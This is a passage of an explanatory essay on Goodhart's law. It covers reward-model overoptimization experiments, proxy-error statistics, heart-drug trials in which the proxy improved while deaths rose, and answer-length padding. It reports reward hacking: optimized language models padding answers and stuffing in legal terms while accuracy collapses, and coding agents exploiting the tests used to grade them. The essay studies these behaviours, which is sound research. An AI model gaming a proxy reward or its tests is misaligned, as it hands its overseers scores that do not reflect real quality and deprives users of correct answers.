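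Majka and El-Mhamdi prove results for two forms of dependence between the goal and the error. In the first, the two are jointly normal. If the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 0.25 and their covariance is zero, items that score above a high threshold m have an average true value of about 0.8m. This average is about 0.71m with a covariance of 0.25, and about m with a covariance of −0.25. Dependence changes how much the true value rises, but Goodhart's law stays benign as long as the goal varies more than the error.

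In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small, so selection drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold divides the average goal by about 4 if the tail parameter b is 3, and by about 16 if b is 5. With a lighter tail, a very large error hardly ever occurs unless the goal is close to zero, so finding one is stronger evidence of a bad item. The example is artificial, but it shows that the tail of a proxy's error is not enough to judge the proxy.

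### What measurements of reward models have found

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models in 2024, a small one from the OpenAssistant project based on the language model Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter outputs from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chat model's outputs were roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavier tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on the chat model's outputs because a developer would start training from a similar model.

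They measured the tail of M and used it to infer the tail of the error. If M is light-tailed, a heavy-tailed error is unlikely, because the goal would also have to be heavy-tailed and cancel it. The sample size limits this inference more firmly, since a sample of 16,000 would miss an error that affected one output in 100,000 about 85% of the time.

Later measurements mostly agree. *BEACON* (2025) reports that the Nemotron reward model's scores are roughly normal for correct and for incorrect answers separately, except for some extremely low scores, which cannot win a best-of-n selection. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) compares a Skywork reward model's scores on competition mathematics questions with a normal curve. In nine examples, the top fifth of the scores fitted the curve well and the rest did not, but the top fifth is much less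 extreme than the top one in 10,000. Zhang and colleagues also describe the common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, which is why they had to create heavy tails.

Two other results could be mistaken for evidence of heavy-tailed error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts are clearly not normally distributed. But all four distributions have their longer tail on the low side, and the scores come from the model that stands in for the goal, so they don't measure the error directly. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports tails from light to heavy across 500 prompts. Its scores run from 0 to 1, though, and "heavy" there means that many answers score close to the maximum. A score with an upper limit cannot be heavy-tailed in the sense that the theorems require.

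These figures describe how the scores are distributed, but for selection it matters more whether the top-scoring answers are good. Two groups checked this on tasks with verifiable answers. Hsu and colleagues tested best-of-n selection on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 candidates. Accuracy rose at first but typically fell again as n grew, even though the winners' scores kept rising. Gui and colleagues found less harm, though with fewer candidates. They used existing sets of 32 answers per prompt, written by four language models on five kinds of task. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, more selection rarely made answers worse, and it did so only in code generation. They also had four reward models score 256 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. When the reward models saw both question and answer, selection did no detectable harm up to n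 = 256. For one reward model that saw only the answers, the share of correct winners on the harder problems peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by about six percentage points by n = 256.

These results hold only for the numbers of answers tested. In simulations with bounded goals, Gui and colleagues found that the goal had begun to fall by n = 512 when the error's tail was very heavy. With a milder heavy tail, it was still rising at n = 512, although their theorem implies that it must eventually fall. In this case, 512 answers were too few to distinguish the error from normal noise.

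Gui and colleagues propose that a developer take a set of prompts with known correct answers and check whether the few top-scoring answers to each are better than the average answer. If they are not, the developer lowers n, then tests the new limit on prompts not used to choose it. On their data, this check was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit would help. The check takes more work when errors are rarer, because someone has to verify enough answers for the rare mistakes to appear among them.

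Tail thickness also leaves some evidence unexplained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that performance on the goal falls under continued optimization, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors are not independent, because the answers a reward model overrates most may have features that people dislike.

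## Reward models of increasing size: when optimization leaves the measured range

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI ran the founding experiment on this decline in 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used language models from the GPT-3 series, which are small and old by current standards, but most later work copies its design. The researchers varied reward model quality and optimization strength separately to see how each affects the divergence.

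### A large model in place of human judges

Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, because the differences in quality are small and each measurement needs many judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore defined G as the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that a neural network adjusts in training), which they called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for checking.

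They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n selection (n up to 60,000) and, separately, reinforcement learning. On average, gold scores rose and then fell, while proxy scores kept rising.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters gave "A sponge" the highest score among 10 answers, but among 100 answers it gave the highest score to one about tornadoes. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores on a single question vary erratically, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

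### The two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized system and the original one, and set the original system's average score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward closely follows

d(a − b d) for best-of-n selection, and

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. They chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000, which it did well. The second formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse or needed an extra constant.

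The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a value of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a value of b × exp(a/b − 1). The table shows the effect of halving b while a stays at 1, using illustrative values of b.

| Method | b | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone |
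|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 0.125 | 16 | 2 | 64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 403 | 5.0 | 2,981 |

Halving b moves the best-of-n peak from about 150 candidates to about 24 million, the point where the proxy with the original b has lost everything it gained. As long as b is above zero, a decline still follows the new peak.

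The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. If we write it as pd, the divergence under best-of-n is (p − a)d + bd². At any fixed d, halving b halves the second term. But a developer who uses the better proxy to optimize up to the new peak in gold reward doubles d, and both terms double along with the gold reward. This is the same trade-off as in the A/B tests.

### What moves a and b

For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly as the proxies grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted every proxy, and only b fell. The trends were approximately linear in the logarithm of the number of parameters. If b kept falling this way, it would reach zero at some finite size and the decline would disappear. But the largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, half as many as the gold model. A proxy with the same architecture as the gold model may also eventually learn to imitate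 it, so the trend is not a sound basis for extrapolating to human judges.

The amount of data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance. Above that number they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The improvement came from new comparisons rather than repeated ones, since four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them.

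Earlier work could not find a clean law for the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, proposes one. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-n selection reached was a constant plus a multiple of the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With exact labels, this curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation. On this curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 improves the peak about as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

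Aouad and colleagues also trained proxies on deliberately noisy labels, a third of which contradicted the gold model's ranking. The same curve fitted slightly less well (about 95% to 96%). They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. The improvement from more data therefore reflects coverage of more prompts at least as much as greater precision on any one prompt.

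Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not overoptimize a proxy much sooner than a smaller one. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger model gained less from optimization only because it started from better answers.

Two sizes are little evidence, and later results do not agree. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites experiments in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. Those experiments trained the models directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model, so a single network both learned the preferences and acted on them. The larger model may therefore have done better because it measured the preferences better. The same review cites work on misspecified rewards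 in which more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

In the 2022 experiment, a stronger KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. KL divergence also doesn't measure optimization pressure equally well for every method. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Comparing reward models within best-of-n is fair because, as *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) points out, they all face the same pressure at a given n.

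### Whether a is regressional and b extremal

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants using Manheim and Garrabrant's varieties. With independent normal noise alone, as in the A/B tests, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. They therefore attribute the gap between a and the slope of the proxy score to regressional divergence. They attribute the decline, and so most of b, to extremal divergence, because optimization moves the answers away from the proxy's training data. On this reading, b falls with size because larger proxies remain reliable further from their training data.

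Under independent normal noise, a system that uses its KL budget as efficiently as possible gains √2 × ρ × d, where ρ is the correlation between M and G and G has variance 1, so a more accurate proxy should have a larger a. But in reinforcement learning a did not change with proxy size, although larger proxies generally predicted better. One possible explanation is that so much of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes irrelevant to the reward that a mostly reflects the training method.

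The constant b depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that optimization favours, so an imperfect proxy need not produce a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. That proxy still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting by its scores does no harm. The same article reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) that found four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

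A positive b does not prove that optimization has left the measured range, either. Best-of-n selection can only pick answers the original system gives, and in the 2022 experiment the same kind of system supplied the proxy's training data. Selection moved towards answers that were rare in that data, and the gold reward still fell. Kwa and colleagues suggested that errors depending on the goal could produce the same curve. Reinforcement learning can go further, to answers that no realistic sample from the original system would contain.

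The extremal explanation needs a separate test. If the proxy fails because it has no data from the region where the optimized system now operates, an equal amount of data from that region should help.

### Fresh comparisons from the new region

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained a small language model over four rounds. In each round, the current model answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the answers, and a new proxy with 70 million parameters learned from the labels. In one version, each proxy learned only from the newest comparisons, so the fourth proxy had no more data than the first, but its comparisons came from a model that had already been optimized.

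With the first proxy, the gold reward fell below that of the original model once the KL divergence passed about 200. With the fourth proxy, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The amount of data did not change, so it cannot explain the difference. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores during training. In every round, the two distributions became more similar as the model approached the answers in the latest comparisons, then diverged again as it went beyond them. This is good evidence that leaving the measured range accounts for much of the decline under reinforcement learning.

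The amount of data mattered too. Proxies trained on the comparisons from all four rounds did best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. For a fixed amount of data, mixing comparisons from all rounds was slightly better than using only the newest.

These results separate Manheim and Garrabrant's two sources of extremal divergence. When the training data cover too little of a proxy's ordinary range, more comparisons from that range improve the proxy, as in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues, where one system produced both the training answers and the candidates. After a change of regime, the developer has to collect comparisons under the new conditions, and again after further optimization.

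How much can repeated retraining achieve? Gao and colleagues worked out a forecast from their law. Suppose a developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a fresh proxy for each, and that a and b stay the same. Each round earns (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), so the total is

d(a − b log d + b log k).

Retraining over k rounds adds b × d × log k and leaves the a term unchanged, so it reduces extremal error but not regressional error. In this formula, the peak is k times as far out and k times as high, so each additional round raises it by the same amount. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

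In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four in every version they tried. The formula assumes that each round continues from where the last one ended. When they did that, the model overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Restarting from the original model in each round, with the improved proxy, was the most robust choice. Continuing likely failed because the formula has each round stop after a short distance, while their rounds ran well past the peak, and fresh measurement is much better at preventing overoptimization than at reversing it.

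### Averaging several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and average their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. This works only as far as the mistakes really differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between them, the variance of the averaged error is

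σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 60% of a single judge's, twenty reduce it to about 53%, and no number of judges reduces it below 50%. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors are no heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, the expected overestimate of the answer selected from n candidates, apart from any offset common to all answers, is at most √(2v log n), where v is essentially this variance. Because this bound depends on the square root of v, even an unlimited number of judges lowers it by only about 29% at ρ = 0.5, and selecting from more candidates raises it again.

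A developer cannot detect an error that all the judges share by looking only at their scores. If every judge overrates confident answers by one point, they give the same scores that accurate judges would give if confident answers were one point better. The judges agree in both cases, so a developer who treats agreement as a sign of reliability will miss the error. Telling the two cases apart requires a measurement from outside the group.

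Experiments have found the same limit. Afrin and Shihab summarize earlier studies in which averaging reward models often reduced overoptimization, most of all when the models already differed before reward-model training, but did not remove failures common to all of them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and the average of their judgements served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then declined with longer training while the reward kept rising, although the reward curve was smoother than with a single judge. One of the four judges was the model being trained, which may have made the group easier to exploit, but the other three stayed fixed and came from different developers.

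Wolf and colleagues averaged the proxies from successive rounds. With small proxies, this was not clearly better than using the latest one alone. With proxies of 160 million parameters, it came close to the result of pooling all the comparisons. The larger size may have made averaging more effective, but this was only one increase in size.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close enough to the true reward, the gains from optimizing it carry over to the true reward, and that an ensemble's average approaches this condition at a known rate. However, the paper measures closeness as an average over the original system's answers, so rare, large errors barely affect the measure, as with the usual accuracy checks.

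### Stopping before the decline

If the decline comes at a predictable point, a developer can stop before it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a rule for when to stop in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. A computer can find the best behaviour in these environments exactly, so the experiments involved no learned reward model and no unfamiliar inputs. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one in various proportions, then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

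They describe each possible behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Together, the possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which reward rises. The optimizer starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. As long as this direction makes an angle of less than 90° with the true reward's, both rewards rise. When the optimizer reaches a face, it can only slide along it, which turns its path away from the proxy's direction and sometimes against the true reward's. The relation between the two rewards stays the same throughout, and the true reward falls because of the limits on what behaviour is possible, as in Garrabrant's example of candidates inside a circle.

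The stopping rule follows from the angles. Suppose the developer knows that the proxy is within an angle θ of the true reward. A step at less than 90° − θ to the proxy's direction cannot lower the true reward. A step at a wider angle might. The proxy reward earned per unit of distance shows the angle of the step, because it falls as the path turns away. The developer should therefore stop when it drops below sin θ times its highest possible value:

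| Angle between proxy and true reward, at most | Stop when the proxy reward per step falls below |
|---|---|
| 30° | 50% of the maximum |
| 10° | 17% of the maximum |
| 1° | 1.7% of the maximum |

A better proxy allows the developer to go on for longer, and only a perfect one makes stopping unnecessary.

The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward consistent with θ might fall, even though most of them would still be rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was closer to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues note that if the developer underestimates the angle θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Estimating θ requires some independent access to the true reward, such as expert judgement, which the developer lacked to begin with.

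Aouad and colleagues derive a stopping point from the amount of data instead. In their theoretical model, with rewards of standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than σ√(2K) from a KL budget of K, or more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) from M comparisons, where p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. They recommend a KL budget that grows like log(pM). The second limit is 3.9σ when pM = 1,000 and 5.4σ with a thousand times more data. Best-of-n selection has a KL divergence of about log n − 1, so the number of candidates a dataset can support grows at most roughly in proportion to the dataset's size.

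In this model, the gold reward levels off beyond the budget instead of falling, because the proxy scores each answer at its exact expected value given the comparisons. An answer the comparisons provide no information about therefore gets only the average score. In practice, reward models give confident scores to unfamiliar answers, and those scores can be far too high. A proxy that gave only the average score to answers outside its data would turn the decline into a plateau, even without new data.

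### What a gold model cannot show

In these experiments the gold model's score is G by definition, so its own mistakes never count as divergence. Given 30,000 answers to the riddle, the 12-million-parameter proxy chose one that described a pothole. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55, above the 0.48 it had given to "A sponge", the solution. The choice therefore counted as an improvement, though most people would have considered it a mistake.

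Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. One of their examples is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to only appear to grasp a ball. The mismatch probably grows with optimization, because a gold model learns from human judgements of a limited range of answers and, like its proxies, has to extrapolate at high KL divergence. With real people as judges, the decline may therefore start earlier than the synthetic curves suggest.

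A gold model may also share errors with the proxies, since both are language models. In the 2022 experiment, all of them had the GPT-3 architecture. Aouad and colleagues used models from two different developers, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Afrin and Shihab show that one stronger judge isn't enough to establish whether the other judges share errors, because random error in the reference looks exactly like a mistake that all the judges share. They propose two references with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a judge from outside the group.

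Accuracy on the school mathematics problems, which can be checked exactly, also rose and then fell, so the gold model did not create the decline. But results on such tasks are weak evidence about open-ended questions, for which developers most need reward models. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with full training to future work.

The laws also do not cover systems that deliberately manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought 2022 models were not capable enough to do this, but warned that the laws might break down once models were. That warning matters more now that coding agents exploit the tests used to grade them.

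## Heart drugs that improved the measure but not survival

In the reward-model experiments, larger proxy models and new comparisons postponed the decline because the original proxy had predicted the goal badly. In two large trials of heart drugs, the proxy predicted the goal well and doctors could measure it accurately. The drugs moved the proxy in the intended direction, but treated patients died at a higher rate than controls.

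### Fewer irregular beats, more deaths

After a heart attack, many people have premature ventricular beats, which are extra heartbeats that begin in the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes them as a risk factor for cardiac death and cites work in which such irregular rhythms predicted death independently of how well the heart's main pumping chamber worked. Doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress the beats, but the investigators of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) acknowledged in their *Preliminary report* (1989) that nobody knew whether this saved lives.

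CAST enrolled patients between six days and two years after a heart attack. They had at least six premature beats an hour on a portable monitor and few or no symptoms. G was survival, and M was the rate of premature beats. The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose beats the drugs suppressed, so the proxy had already responded in everyone they went on to compare. They then gave 755 of these patients one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 a placebo, choosing at random. NEJM Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, gives the total deaths after an average of ten months as 63 and 26. By cause, they were:

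| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients given the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% of those given a placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Nearly three-quarters of the extra deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths. Fainting, heart failure and dangerous but non-fatal rhythms were about equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the danger. A doctor following a single patient would have seen the premature beats decline and had no reason to worry.

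A third drug, moricizine, did no better. Investigators stopped its trial early because too many patients died of heart problems in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit looked unlikely, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II*. The American College of Cardiology, in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), advised doctors to abandon treatment aimed solely at suppressing these beats. However, doctors later applied the finding to many other heart conditions that the trial had not studied, according to the 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

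### Higher HDL, more deaths

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles carry cholesterol in the blood, partly back to the liver for removal. People with more HDL cholesterol have less heart disease. *Illuminating HDL* (Rader 2007) describes how this association and the discovery of people in Japan who had extremely high HDL because they lacked a protein called CETP gave researchers the idea of blocking CETP with a drug. The association also held in patients taking statins, the standard drugs for lowering low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol. NEJM Journal Watch noted that low HDL still predicted coronary events when these patients had low LDL.

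Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, tested Pfizer's CETP blocker torcetrapib on 15,067 people with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All of them took the statin atorvastatin, and about half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) gives the rise as 34.2 milligrams per decilitre, against 0.5 with the statin alone.

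The trial's safety board, which reviewed major events every month, counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group on 1 December 2006, Pfizer told the trade publication Pink Sheet (2006). Pfizer ended the drug's development the next day. Median follow-up was 550 days instead of the planned four and a half years. In the final analysis, 1.2% of the torcetrapib group had died, compared with 0.8% of the comparison group, and 6.2% had suffered a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0%. The torcetrapib group had 49 cardiovascular deaths and 40 deaths from other causes, while the comparison group had 35 and 20.

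Rader considers two explanations for the harm. The first is a side effect specific to torcetrapib, which raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone. Other CETP blockers do not do this. The side effect probably contributed to the cardiovascular deaths, although patients whose blood pressure rose little or not at all died more often (1.5%) than those with a larger rise (0.9%). It less easily explains the other deaths, which included nine from infection, compared with none in the comparison group. The second explanation is that blocking CETP is harmful, perhaps because it changes HDL particles, which also play a part in immune defence. Barter and colleagues could not rule this out.

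Rader also points out that, among patients taking torcetrapib, those whose HDL rose the most had fewer major cardiovascular events. So M still predicted G within the treated group, and an analyst who saw only those patients might have recommended a higher dose.

### Genetic evidence on HDL and LDL

Researchers can sometimes estimate a proxy's causal effect without giving anyone a drug. In Mendelian randomization, they compare people who inherited gene variants that raise a blood measure with people who did not. Parents pass variants on more or less at random, so diet and exercise should differ little between the two groups. If raising the measure protects the heart, the carriers should have fewer heart attacks.

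*CANHEART*, an article on whether HDL is a risk factor specific to cardiovascular disease, brings together both kinds of estimate. The figures below are odds ratios for a heart attack per standard deviation of each measure, with 95% intervals. A ratio below 1 means fewer heart attacks.

| Measure | Observed association | Genetic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |
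| LDL cholesterol | 1.54 (1.45–1.63) | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |

On a logarithmic scale, the genetic estimate for HDL is about 15% of the observed association, but its interval runs from about 80% of the association to a harmful effect. For LDL, the genetic estimate is larger than the observed association, perhaps because inherited differences in LDL last a lifetime.

The HDL result depends partly on which gene one studies. A variant of the gene *LIPG* raises HDL considerably, and researchers expected it to lower the odds of a heart attack by 13%. A study with about 21,000 cases of heart disease found no effect (odds ratio 0.99, interval 0.88 to 1.11). *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* repeats the comparison with about 123,000 cases and finds an odds ratio of 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95), which is close to the original expectation and within the earlier interval. The enzyme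 that *LIPG* encodes breaks down fats in HDL particles and may leave them less able to take up cholesterol, so carriers of the variant may have HDL that works better as well as more of it. Even so, *CANHEART* reports that other CETP blockers and niacin, which also raises HDL, had failed to improve patients' outcomes in large trials by the time it was published.

LDL remained a useful proxy when doctors acted on it. Neeli and Rader, in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein (CETP) Inhibitors*, credit statins with revolutionizing the prevention and treatment of coronary heart disease by lowering LDL, and note that high-risk patients do better at still lower levels. Together with the genetic estimate, this is good evidence that LDL lies on the causal path to heart disease. But even a proxy with this support can mislead when a new drug changes it. Torcetrapib cut LDL by about a quarter, yet patients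 who took it did worse.

### Why a more accurate measure does not help

Suppose that an underlying condition U, such as general metabolic health, drives both M and G. Let U have variance 1, let G equal U, and let M equal U plus an independent measurement error with variance v. The correlation between M and G is then 1/√(1 + v), which approaches 1 as v approaches 0. As in the A/B tests, people whose M happens to be 2 have an average G of 2/(1 + v). A drug that adds 2 to everyone's M without changing U does not change G.

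| Error variance v | Correlation between M and G | Average G of people whose M is 2 | Change in G when a drug adds 2 to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.98 | 0 |

The third column gives the right forecast for someone who uses M to pick out healthy people. A doctor who mistakes it for the effect of the drug will expect a gain of 1.00 with the crude measure and 1.98 with the accurate one, so better measurement nearly doubles the disappointment. Collecting more patients of the same kind would make the doctor more confident without correcting the mistake.

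This model explains why the two trials found no benefit, but it predicts no harm. To explain harm, it needs a second route from the drug to G, such as torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure. If this route lowers G by h, the treated group's average G falls by h, no matter how precisely M is measured.

The three kinds of causal intervention that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish have different consequences for patients.

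A shared-cause intervention changes U itself. If exercise improves everyone's metabolic health, both M and G rise, as the doctor wants. But once everyone has the same high U, only the separate errors in M and G still vary, so M no longer helps to identify who is healthier. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, and their scores on two different tests then correlate less than before.

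In an intermediary intervention, G affects X, X affects M, and someone sets X. For example, an infection irritates the airways, which causes a cough. A medicine that soothes the airways quiets the cough, so the cough is no longer evidence about the infection. CAST may have been another example. If a damaged heart makes the muscle irritable, and irritable muscle produces premature beats, then a drug that calms the muscle would suppress the beats without repairing the heart. This is a guess, because the investigators never found the mechanism.

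Someone can also set M directly, and torcetrapib came close to doing so. It blocks CETP, which moves cholesterol out of HDL particles into other particles. Rader describes this as probably the main route by which HDL cholesterol returns to the liver. Blocking this route would raise the amount of cholesterol in HDL even if no more of it left the body. In a study that Rader cites, torcetrapib slowed the turnover of HDL and did not change how much cholesterol and related substances patients excreted. However, HDL from treated patients did draw more cholesterol out of certain cells in the laboratory.

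### Trials, causal inference and measuring the goal

A randomized trial that counts deaths avoids the problem because it measures G and because random assignment makes U about equal in both groups. But such a trial can need many patients, especially when deaths are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference in deaths at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 370 patients per group with CAST's death rates and nearly 10,000 per group with torcetrapib's. Detecting a 72% rise in HDL would take a small fraction of those 10,000, which is why drug developers use proxies.

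Precision also matters in estimating the effect on G, and it improves with more deaths in a trial or more cases in a genetic study. The *LIPG* result changed for this reason. Genetic studies put no patients at risk, but they show the effect of a gene, and a drug that moves the same measure may have other effects. The genetic evidence could not have revealed torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone, for example.

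For predicting who will fall ill, HDL and premature beats remain useful, and there a more accurate reading does improve the result.

### Answer length as a sign of quality

Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. He thought most AI systems did not act in environments where it arises, and that those that did could easily avoid it. Reinforcement learning on language models has since created such an environment, because training changes the answers that the reward model scores.

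Answer length, Gao and colleagues' example, is the obvious candidate for a non-causal feature. They expected such features to behave like regressional error and treated random noise as a special case of them. They also used length as an example of extremal divergence, in which longer answers are better within the training data but not beyond it. In other experiments, they had seen optimized systems write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

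Suppose that an answer's quality is its informativeness, with variance 1. The reward model reads informativeness with an error of variance v, and length equals informativeness plus unrelated influences of variance w. If all these quantities are normal and independent, the most accurate score is

(reading/v + length/w) / (1 + 1/v + 1/w).

| Error in reading informativeness (v) | Unrelated influences on length (w) | Weight on length | Score gained by 3 units of padding | Quality gained |
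|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues' expectation holds under best-of-n selection because nothing pads the answers. Length is still informative about their quality, and the winner's quality matches its score on average. A cruder score would leave an ordinary regressional gap. In reinforcement learning, however, the system can learn to pad its answers. Every point it gains by padding widens the gap between score and quality by a full point, whereas under regressional error part of each extra point is real improvement.

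The table also qualifies the lesson from the drug trials. As the last two rows show, padding raises the score ten times as much when length and quality are more closely linked in the training data as it does when informativeness is measured more precisely. Measuring a cause of the goal more precisely therefore reduces causal divergence, while a tighter correlation between the goal and a mere sign of it increases the divergence. Even in the last row, a system with no limit on length can still raise its score by padding, and it will eventually produce answers far longer than any in the training data.

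*On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, reaches a related conclusion in a more general setting. A model that learns from data without accounting for the data's causal structure, they conclude, ends up misaligned with the true goal. They distinguish three causal structures, of which a hidden common cause is the classic case.

Causal reward modelling tries to make the score depend only on features that improve an answer. The equivalent of a drug trial would be to pad a random half of existing answers without adding information, then ask people to judge them all again. Length would vary independently of informativeness in the new comparisons, so the reward model could learn how much length matters by itself. This would not work if the judges were impressed by length, since their preferences would contain the same mistake.

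### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on a reward made entirely of surface features. The model answered yes-or-no legal questions from 16 tasks. A program scored each answer on its number of citations, number of legal terms and length, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. In each training step the model wrote eight answers per question, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Because the program only counted these features, M had almost no random error.

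The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 questions not used in training, answers grew from 107 to 193 words, and the number of legal terms per answer rose from about 0.1 to 1.1. The share of correct answers fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7%.

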